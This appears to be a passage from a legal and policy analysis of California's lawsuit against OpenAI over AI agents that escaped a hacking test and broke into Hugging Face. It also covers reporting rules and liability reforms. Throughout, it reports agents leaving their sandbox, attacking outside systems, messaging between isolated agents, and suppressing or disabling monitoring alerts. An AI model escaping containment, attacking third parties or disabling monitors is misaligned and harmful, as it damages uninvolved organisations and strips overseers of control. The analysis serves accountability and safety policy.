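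Under California's Civil Code, a nuisance includes anything that obstructs the free use of property and so interferes with people's enjoyment of it. It is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once, as a polluted river does. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable, and judges decide whether it is unreasonable partly by weighing the harm against the social value of the conduct. Bonta argues that the break-ins obstructed the use of property and that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone with a connected device. OpenAI could reply that each break-in harmed a particular owner, and that several private wrongs do not make a public nuisance. California's best answer is that the testing still puts everyone else at risk, so this claim may depend more on how OpenAI tests its models now than on what happened in July.

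The state has good reasons not to sue for negligence. Without a negligence claim, it does not have to show that OpenAI owed anyone a duty to prevent financial loss, or that the state itself lost anything. The difference can be large. In 2019, local businesses lost their negligence claim over the gas leak near Los Angeles, but state and local officials had already settled their public nuisance and unfair competition claims with the gas company for $119.5 million.

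Bonta wants the court to forbid the unfair practices and order OpenAI to end the nuisance. He also asks for restitution, the surrender of profits, civil penalties and legal fees. Hugging Face would probably gain little from these remedies. Restitution normally returns what a defendant took from its victims, and OpenAI did not receive the money that Hugging Face spent on its clean-up.

The penalties could be trivial or very large, depending on how the judge counts violations. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The two defendants are the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit OpenAI Group. If the judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. If the judge instead counted each of the 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's reconstruction,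 it would be $88 million. Penalties for misleading statements could be even larger, because a judge might count each time the public received one. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. Judges setting these penalties must consider how serious, persistent and wilful the misconduct was, so OpenAI's degree of fault would affect the amount even if California could establish a violation without proving fault.

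### Why a ruling could bear on reasonable care

Some nuisance claims are negligence claims under another name. In *Melton v. Boustred* (2010), a man posted an open invitation to a party on MySpace, and strangers beat and stabbed some of the people who came. A California appeals court held that he owed them no duty to prevent the attack, and rejected their nuisance claim because it relied on the same alleged carelessness. OpenAI could cite this case to argue that California must prove a breach of the standard of care.

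California would probably answer that OpenAI created the danger knowingly. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), another appeal court held paint companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was hazardous. If the judge accepts that comparison, the trial will focus more on what OpenAI actually knew than on what it should have known.

A judge would decide the case without a jury. California's Supreme Court held in 2020 that defendants have no right to a jury in Unfair Competition Law cases, even when the state seeks penalties. Judges also decide whether to order abatement. If either side asked, the judge would have to explain the decision in writing, and other labs could then see which precautions the judge thought were missing.

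A trial judge's ruling would not bind other courts, though a published appeal decision would bind trial courts in California. Hugging Face might also be able to use a finding against OpenAI in its own lawsuit, if the issue was identical and the first judge had to decide it. A finding that a careful lab would have had someone ready to answer alerts might help Hugging Face, but a finding that OpenAI's publicity misled customers would not. If California and OpenAI settled, there would probably be no findings to use.

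An injunction would have to specify what OpenAI must do in enough detail for a court to enforce it. Vinyas considers the state's request somewhat underspecified, so the judge might have to work out what adequate containment involves. The resulting requirements would draw on what people have learned since July, so they could guide later tests, but a court should not use them to decide whether OpenAI was careless when it designed the July test.

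### The allegations about fault

California Attorney General Bonta alleges in the complaint that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". He also alleges that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, knew that its models behaved unpredictably, and had assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta makes these factual claims "on information and belief", and no court has tested them.

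Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

California alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) notes that the state's press release gives the figure as "at least 80". Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already made 27 of these incidents public, while Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches* (2026) gives 28.

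Nobody has publicly established how many of the 80 came before July. The complaint's opening summary gives the total without dates, in a passage about attacks that OpenAI and others have identified since the one on Hugging Face. An incident identified in September could have happened in May, just as Anthropic found its January break-in only in August. The date of discovery therefore matters as much as the date of the incident:

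- If OpenAI knew in June that agents had escaped, it had notice before the July test.
- If agents escaped in June but OpenAI found out in September, it had notice in July only if a careful lab would have found out sooner.
- If agents escaped in August, the escape could not have warned OpenAI before July, but it is evidence of how well OpenAI responded to the first attack.

The figure is also hard to interpret without the number of test runs. Eighty failures in 8,000 runs would be a rate of one in 100, while 80 in 8 million would be one in 100,000. "Lost control" may also cover an agent that disobeyed instructions without leaving its sandbox, which would not be a containment failure.

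Bonta blames OpenAI for the lack of detail. His office served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He alleges that OpenAI has answered his subpoenas only with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. If true, this would be a reason to distrust OpenAI's account, but it would not show that the July test was careless.

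### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied by email to the Associated Press, as Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports. OpenAI also gave CNBC a statement, which Smalley quotes. The company said that since the attack it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address what it calls misaligned model activity. It had:

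- published a detailed technical report
- commissioned and published a separate independent report
- notified the affected organisations
- strengthened safeguards across its research systems
- created a framework for identifying and disclosing further misalignment

OpenAI added that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". It said it took misalignment seriously and would keep engaging constructively with Bonta's office, sharing information and working towards industry-wide safety standards. On the day Bonta sued, OpenAI also announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing, according to Mills (2026) in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*.

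Nearly all of this concerns what OpenAI did after July. It does not address the allegation that OpenAI missed earlier signs or explain why the test seemed safe enough at the time. However, a company facing a lawsuit would be unwise to argue those points in a press statement.

The later safeguards matter much more to the remedy, because a judge has less reason to order changes that OpenAI has already made. California would respond that the danger continues. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta also cites research OpenAI published about a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

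OpenAI's published investigations may help California's case too. Bonta's figures for how many agents took part match those in METR's report. A lab watching this case might therefore decide not to invite such an investigation.

### What each allegation could prove

Bonta's allegations support different parts of a negligence case, and a court would need different evidence for each.

| Allegation | What it would help to prove | Evidence that could decide it |
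|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had warned of AI cyberattacks for nearly a decade | Foresight of the general danger | The date and wording of each warning |
| The testing environment was "flawed and exploitable" | That reasonable testing would have revealed the route | Security reviews from before July, and trials in a rebuilt sandbox |
| OpenAI tested without proper oversight | Failure to take an ordinary precaution | Alert records, staff rotas and the cost of having someone on call |
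| OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape | Notice | Network records from June, and proof of who saw them |
| OpenAI broke its own policies | That it had thought a precaution practical | The policies, and any recorded reason for departing from them |
| OpenAI lost control more than 80 times | Notice, but only from incidents it knew or should have known about before the July test | When each incident happened, when OpenAI found it and how serious it was |

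The sandbox is good evidence that OpenAI foresaw the general danger, so the old warnings add little, especially if they were about criminals using AI to hack.

The phrase "entirely foreseeable" may partly reflect hindsight, since any sandbox looks exploitable after an escape. One test is whether Bonta could have made the same accusation on 7 July, the day before the agents reached the internet. With access to OpenAI's plans, he could have objected that the company was testing hacking agents without their usual filters. But he could not have known that the environment was exploitable unless somebody had already found a weakness in it.

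Bonta's claim that the attack was the predictable result of a culture of growth has a similar weakness, because people can blame almost any accident on a company's culture afterwards. He wrote in a newsletter that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", as quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The attack alone is not good evidence of that, but an email in which a manager cancelled a security check to meet a deadline would be.

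Whether OpenAI could have discovered the route depends on what its staff had already seen. According to a ChatGPT-written analysis of the complaint, published in *California sued OpenAI* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), Bonta alleges that researchers had already observed unauthorised internet access, messages between supposedly isolated agents and attempts to exploit internal systems. An AI-written summary is weak evidence of what a legal document contains. But if the complaint does make this allegation and it proves true, it would be much stronger evidence that OpenAI could have discovered the route than a decade of general warnings. OpenAI would then have to show that the earlier agents had used a different route, or that it had reasonable grounds to think it had fixed the problem.

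Monitoring is probably California's strongest point. The alert that led investigators to the attack came 11 days after the agents reached the internet, and California could criticise that delay without showing that anyone should have known about the flaw.

The October disclosure about suppressed alerts complicates this argument. If the July agents could also have suppressed alerts, an on-call engineer might never have received one, and OpenAI could say that hiring an engineer would have made no difference. California would reply that a careful lab keeps its monitoring out of its agents' reach. To win on that point, California would need evidence that engineers recommended this separation before July.

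The allegation that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs covers two different kinds of fault. If staff saw that agents had escaped and continued the test, OpenAI may have been reckless. If the evidence was in a log that nobody read, OpenAI was at most negligent, and only if a careful lab would have read the log.

OpenAI says the agents first accessed the internet three days before the break-in, but Bonta refers to signs in the preceding weeks. He may mean agents in earlier tests, or he may dispute OpenAI's date. Network records from June could show which, and they may be the most important evidence in the case.

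In a negligence claim, any breach by OpenAI of its own policies is only evidence that it failed to take reasonable care. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a company that promises the public constant oversight and doesn't provide it may be liable for deception, even if reasonable care didn't require constant oversight. A careless lab that had promised nothing would not be liable on that claim. A win for California on deception alone would therefore be a poor guide to the standard of care.

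One of OpenAI's commitments was in a binding agreement, not just an internal policy. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, describes the agreement, which Bonta signed in 2025 when he cleared OpenAI's restructuring. It required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. The minutes could show whether the committee considered the July test. OpenAI might argue that the requirement did not extend to experimental models.

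### Whether every lab's problem is anyone's excuse

OpenAI could turn its remark about "every major AI lab" into a defence based on custom. If most leading labs relied on a single layer of containment before July, as Anthropic largely did, OpenAI could argue that it took the usual precautions.

The same remark could help California prove notice. If every major lab had identified the problem before July, OpenAI knew or should have known about it, and should have had a second barrier or someone watching, whatever its competitors did.

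The side that benefits depends on when the labs identified the problem. Anthropic began searching its records only after OpenAI disclosed its own escape, so what every lab knew in November is poor evidence of what OpenAI should have known in early July. California would need earlier evidence, such as incident reports that labs had shared with one another. To support a custom defence, OpenAI would need to show what precautions other labs had taken, since a list of those labs' failures does not prove that their precautions were reasonable.

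The remark may cause OpenAI more trouble in a different lawsuit. On 12 November four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want to halt further development. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies know they cannot reliably control their systems. It cites Anthropic's warning to investors, in a filing that same week, that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

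The nonprofits' argument is in tension with Bonta's. He says that OpenAI left out necessary safeguards, which implies that better ones would have helped. If the nonprofits are right that no safeguard works reliably, it becomes harder to show that a missing one caused the attack, but there is a stronger argument that OpenAI should not have run the test at all. The more OpenAI presents escapes as a problem that no lab has solved, the more it will have to explain why it ran the test.

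### Other lawsuits and the state of the case

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, had sued over the Hugging Face attack on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone else to. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Knowledge is harder to prove than negligence. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of knowing that its agents were out of control.

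LASST also invokes section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026. The section bars a defendant that developed or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". It would also apply to a negligence claim in California, where it should prevent OpenAI from arguing that its agents' choices alone relieve it of responsibility. But defendants can still dispute foreseeability and causation, so the section does not make OpenAI liable for every escape.

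Other states have mostly sued over harm to people who use ChatGPT. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate but coordinated suits that eight state attorneys general announced on 14 October. Vinyas notes that most of the state suits treat the escapes mainly as something OpenAI hid from its customers, although Arkansas and Florida also use them to support public nuisance claims. California's suit is unusual because it treats the owners of the attacked systems and the public as the victims.

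In early December 2026 California's case was still at its first stage. Defendants in the state's courts normally have 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint, so OpenAI's formal response was not due until at least the middle of the month. Its lawyers may begin by asking the judge to dismiss the case without a trial. To rule on that request, the judge would assume that Bonta's factual allegations were true and decide whether they support a legal claim. The ruling could settle whether careless testing can be a public nuisance, but it would not decide whether OpenAI was careless.

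## How regulators can set the standard in advance

The judge in California's case will have to decide how carefully OpenAI ran its July test, already knowing how it ended. If a regulator had written containment rules before July, much of the argument would instead be about whether OpenAI had followed them, which doesn't depend on whether any agents escaped.

### What a fixed rule gains and loses

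Suppose a rule requires labs to disconnect their sandboxes from the internet before a hacking test and to keep an engineer on call. An inspector can check both on the day before the test. A court reviewing an escape a year later has to establish only what the lab did. It doesn't have to estimate how likely the escape was, a judgment that hindsight distorts. The experiments on American judges also suggest that rules help, since knowing the outcome influenced the judges least when precedent guided them.

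Outcomes can still mislead rule-makers, because new rules often follow disasters. The day after OpenAI admitted that its models were behind the July attack, two members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. Klonick says it would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and be able to shut their systems down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Klonick objects that a kill switch addresses the problem of machines that are too powerful, whereas the July attack exposed a badly run test. A poor rule may also be hard to undo. Klonick compares it to website cookie notices, which have survived even though people know they achieve little.

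Rules also go out of date, and AI changes quickly. In the simplified model of containment spending used earlier, where a failure would cost other people $100 million, the best rule would require a lab to spend $9 million. If more capable agents could do $400 million of damage a year later, the best rule would require $19 million. A lab that still followed the old rule would save $10 million and expose other people to an extra $20 million of expected harm.

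To avoid this, a regulator may do better to require a procedure than a result. A rule requiring a result, for example that agents must not reach outside systems, would either impose strict liability for every escape or need a word like "reasonable", which brings back the judgement the rule was meant to avoid. A procedural rule could require a lab, before each test, to let its most capable model try to break out of the sandbox under supervision, as Anthropic now asks its outside testers to do. That check would become more demanding as models improve, without anyone rewriting the rule.

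### California and New York

California's law on the most capable models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including models that get round oversight, but the law doesn't specify how to build or monitor a sandbox. About every three months, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those internal risks.

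Each lab therefore writes much of its own standard. If it breaks its framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This is stricter than negligence law, which treats a company's internal policy only as evidence, but it gives labs a reason to be vague. A promise of "appropriate isolation" is much harder to break than a promise to block internet access. The framework only has to address catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in a single incident. A lab could comply without mentioning break-ins on the scale of July's.

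Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognises four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior"

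According to KQED, OpenAI did not have to report the July attack because nobody was hurt and the harm was not catastrophic, and because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The first reason rules out the first three categories. The second is less convincing, because the exclusion appears only in the fourth category and covers only tests designed to bring out deception against the developer, while OpenAI's test was designed to bring out hacking. If the agents deceived OpenAI to get past its controls, the attack might have been reportable. OpenAI could answer that exploiting a software flaw is not deception, and that breaking into one company does not show a materially greater risk of a billion-dollar disaster.

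Legislators chose this narrow definition. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The state may therefore never hear of a near miss, even if it reveals the same weakness as a disaster. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that it is still strong but that the work is not finished. The law requires an annual review of some definitions, such as that of "frontier model", but not of "critical safety incident".

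New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It copies California's definition of an incident, so a repeat of the July attack would raise the same doubts about whether it had to be reported. Labs must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe it has occurred. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were linked to the attack. If the attack had been reportable, a report would have been due by about 23 July under New York's rule and by 4 August under California's. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, so a shorter deadline would have made little difference. A wider definition of an incident would matter more, especially for incidents that no victim has noticed.

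MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version of the Act dropped a requirement for outside audits. But the Act gives the state's financial regulator rulemaking authority, which the regulator might use to add detail the legislature left out.

### Europe's research exemption

The European Union's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. This category covers the most capable models. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these requirements, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. The code treats loss of control as a risk that companies must assess, and sets a five-day deadline for an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model.

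| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there detailed rules for sandboxes? | No | No | No, though the code of practice gives some guidance |
| Does it cover unreleased models? | Yes, for catastrophic risk | Yes, for catastrophic risk | Disputed |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
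| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European penalty is the only one large enough to affect a leading lab's finances. For a company with €20 billion in sales, it could reach €600 million.

However, the Act may not apply to the July test. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. MLex (2026) explains that the exemption does not cover testing in the real world, and that it is unclear whether it applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems.

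A lab would say that an escape is not a real-world test, and that seems the more natural reading of the Act. The Act defines such a test as one that a company runs outside the laboratory to gather data, and OpenAI was trying to keep its agents inside. The duty to report serious incidents may not help the Commission either, because that duty is linked to market access, according to Küsters in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*.

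The Commission has a better argument from Article 55(1)(b), which requires companies to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. The word "development" would add little if everything before release were exempt. A lab could reply that the duty begins only at release, when the lab must also deal with risks that stem from how it developed the model.

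The exemption would be harder to claim for GPT-5.6 Sol if it was already on the European market when the test began. OpenAI named Sol as one of the models involved and described only the other as "pre-release", while MLex calls the models unreleased.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act can apply once a company releases an AI system to its own staff. This reading does not obviously cover a hacking test, but it could cover some of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in October, in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites during internal use as well as in evaluations.

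English criminal law also has a gap, because a lab that was merely careless about containment may have committed no offence. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the basic hacking offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to gain unauthorised access.

### The investigations in Brussels and Washington

The European Commission could not enforce these parts of the AI Act until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for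 information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the first such requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific advisers on 9 October to discuss losses of control.

The Commission could next open formal proceedings. In early December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that it might do so that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. If the Commission opens a case on that basis, it will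 probably have to defend its reading of the exemption in the EU's courts.

The U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had confirmed sending subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. Axios later reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Subpoenas are part of an investigation and don't mean the FTC has found a violation.

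The FTC has spent more than 20 years deciding whether companies' data security was reasonable, though it has no rule about sandboxes. Under the federal statute, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. This test is close to the Hand formula. The FTC has said that security need not be perfect and that a breach does not by itself prove a violation.

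*FTC v. Wyndham* (2015) shows how the agency uses the test. Hackers broke into the systems of Wyndham, a hotel group, three times in 2008 and 2009 and took card details belonging to more than 600,000 customers. The FTC alleged basic failings, such as missing firewalls and easily guessed passwords. Wyndham argued that nobody had told it what security the law required. A federal appeals court held that Wyndham could have weighed the likely harm against the cost of better security, and should have realized after the second attack that its precautions might fall short. The same reasoning would apply to a lab whose containment fails a second time.

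In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an appeals court threw out an FTC order because it was too vague to enforce. The order required a medical laboratory to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme after it exposed a file on 9,300 patients through a file-sharing program that an employee had installed. An FTC order to improve an AI lab's containment would therefore have to specify the improvements, such as testing each connection before a run.

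The FTC can act before an accident happens, which is the surest way to avoid judging in hindsight. In 2002 it settled a case against Microsoft over exaggerated promises about the security of its Passport sign-in service, even though nobody had found a breach. An unfairness case over the July attack would be harder to bring, because most of the known losses fell on another technology company rather than on consumers. A deception case might be easier if a lab had told its customers that it constantly monitored its experiments.

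### How a safety rule affects a negligence claim

A safety rule can also help a private claimant. Under section 14 of the Restatement (Third), a defendant is negligent if it breaks a statute without an excuse, the statute was meant to prevent the type of accident that happened, and the victim is someone the statute was meant to protect. Suppose a state banned live internet connections during hacking tests, but a lab left one open and its agents used it to wreck a charity's website. The charity would not need an expert to say what a reasonable sandbox looks like. It would still have to prove that the open connection caused the damage, so its claim might fail if the agents had escaped by another route.

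Existing AI laws would give a claimant much less help. SB 53 is aimed at catastrophes, so a lab could argue that it was not meant to prevent a break-in costing a few million dollars. The claim in *Gorris v Scott* failed for a similar reason, because the sheep were washed overboard and the statute was meant to prevent disease. If a lab reports an incident late, the delay did not cause the first victim's loss, which had already happened. A later victim might do better by showing that a prompt report would have led the state to warn other companies or stop the tests.

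Section 669 of California's Evidence Code also softens the rule. Breaking a statute creates a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut by showing that it did what a sensible person trying to obey the law would have done. The presumption applies only to death or injury to a person or property, so Hugging Face would again have to show that a compromised server is damaged property. New York's Act states that it gives private parties no right to sue over violations. A lab would probably argue that a negligence claim based on a violation is a private suit over that violation.

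Obeying a rule helps a defendant less than breaking one hurts it. Under section 16, a company that complies with a statute can still be negligent for omitting further precautions, because legislatures usually set a minimum. SB 53 and the RAISE Act expressly add to existing duties rather than replace them. Compliance is still some evidence of care, and it is more persuasive if the regulator considered the exact precaution in dispute. In the processor example, a lab would benefit greatly if a regulator had considered separate machines and decided they were not worth requiring.

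Rules made in advance only partly protect a careful lab from being judged in hindsight. Even if the lab followed every rule, a jury can still find that it should have done more.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour would close that gap by protecting a company that meets an approved standard. Ohio has had one for data breaches since 2018. It gives a business a defence to tort claims that poor security caused a breach, provided its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A California bill introduced in 2025, SB 813, proposed a similar defence for AI developers certified by private bodies.

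The advantage for AI tests is that an auditor would judge the sandbox before anyone knew how the test would end, like the committee in the drawbridge experiment rather than the jury. A lab would also know what it had to do and have a reason to let outsiders inspect its systems.

The danger is that labs would do only what the standard required. In the simplified model, a mildly biased judge leads a lab to spend $15 million on containment instead of the ideal $9 million. Including expected harm, the total cost to society is then $21.25 million per test instead of $19 million. A safe harbour for labs that spent $9 million would bring spending back to the ideal level. But if the industry persuaded the standard-setters to accept $5 million, the total would be about $21.7 million, slightly worse than under the biased judge. Victims would also have no claim for the extra failures.

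Auditors have reasons to be lenient, too. The lab may be paying them, and Ramakrishnan's doubts about outside testers who depend on labs for access also apply to them. An annual audit could also miss the most ordinary mistakes. Claude reached the internet because somebody misunderstood how a test environment was connected, and an auditor who had approved the written procedures would not have noticed the mistake.

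For now, a rebuttable presumption seems better than a full defence. Courts could presume that a lab's containment was reasonable if it had passed an audit. A claimant could rebut the presumption by proving that the lab had departed from the audited set-up, or had known of a danger that the auditor did not consider. Any containment failure could also suspend the presumption until an auditor had approved the repairs. A full defence would make more sense once auditors knew from experience which sandboxes work.

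### The incentive not to look

All these arrangements depend on labs finding and reporting their own failures. Liability discourages this, as Ramakrishnan argues, because a lab's own research can become evidence against it. Makers of cars, chemicals and consumer products face similar incentives, but their regulators can require tests, reports or recalls. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse in AI because there is so little regulation of this kind.

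A lab's incentives can worsen further after a disaster. A lab that expects to go bankrupt once its victims win in court has little more to lose, so it may gamble on even riskier projects that could earn enough to save it.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider several penalties:

- extra damages, payable to the victim or the government, if a lab that loses in court had not discovered and disclosed the incident, or had not taken reasonable steps to do so
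- extra damages if the lab had not employed credible independent investigators to look for that kind of risk
- personal liability for officers and directors if the lab had no such investigators and caused a catastrophe
- penalties after a catastrophe if the lab had omitted a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the harm

The last of these would base a penalty on the reasoning of *The T.J. Hooper*, and it could backfire if labs kept their best precautions secret in response. The personal penalties would help with insolvency, since directors could still lose their homes if the company went bankrupt.

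The first proposal addresses hidden incidents most directly, but it works only if somebody finds out and sues. Suppose a lab's agents do $10 million of damage and the victim has a one in ten chance of learning who was responsible. If the lab would have to pay in full after disclosing the incident, disclosure costs it $10 million, while silence costs it $1 million on average. A court would have to award ten times the loss to make silence equally expensive, which is about the most the Supreme Court has been willing to allow in punitive cases. The chance of discovery may be low in practice, since two of the companies that Claude broke into had not noticed until Anthropic told them.

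The example of the hidden incident supports Ramakrishnan's view that labs need outside supervision as well as liability. An inspector with access to a lab's records could find a break-in that no victim had noticed, without waiting for a lawsuit.

### The aviation model

American aviation law separates finding out what went wrong from deciding who should pay. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates air accidents and publishes their probable cause. Under 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), nobody may use any part of the Board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages arising from the accident. Airlines and manufacturers can therefore help the investigators without adding to a report that plaintiffs could use against them.

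The rule keeps less evidence out of court than it seems to. The Board's regulations distinguish its investigators' factual reports from its conclusions, and courts can admit the factual material. Investigators can also testify about what they saw, but they can't give opinions on the cause. Claimants hire their own experts to work from the same facts. Excluding the official conclusion also reduces hindsight bias, because an investigator who has spent a year tracing the cause may make it look obvious.

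AI has no equivalent of the aviation rule that keeps accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt incident reports from public records requests, but neither keeps them out of court. California's complaint against OpenAI already contains figures that match METR's report. Copying the aviation rule word for word would not have helped OpenAI much in that case, because the state is mainly seeking penalties and court orders rather than damages.

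The comparison with aviation is imperfect because an airline cannot conceal a crash, whereas a lab may be the only one that knows its agents escaped. The NTSB can demand evidence, and regulations require airliners to carry flight recorders. If an AI lab could choose which logs to keep and which incidents to disclose, barring the investigators' report from court would protect the lab without guaranteeing that anyone learned what happened. Legislators should therefore give labs this protection only if they also have to preserve their records, report escapes and near misses, and let an independent agency inspect the sandbox.

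Reports of near misses might need stronger protection. Pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, which is not their regulator. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar scheme for AI engineers could collect reports of the harmless escapes that SB 53 leaves out.

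Separating investigations from lawsuits would mostly disadvantage victims. Airline passengers on international flights can often get compensation without proving carelessness, so they may not need the investigators' conclusions. But Hugging Face would have to prove negligence, and might struggle to find independent experts. An AI investigation agency could reduce this disadvantage by giving victims the logs and a factual account, and by letting its investigators testify about the facts they found. The agency's opinion on whether the lab should have prevented the escape could still not be used as evidence.
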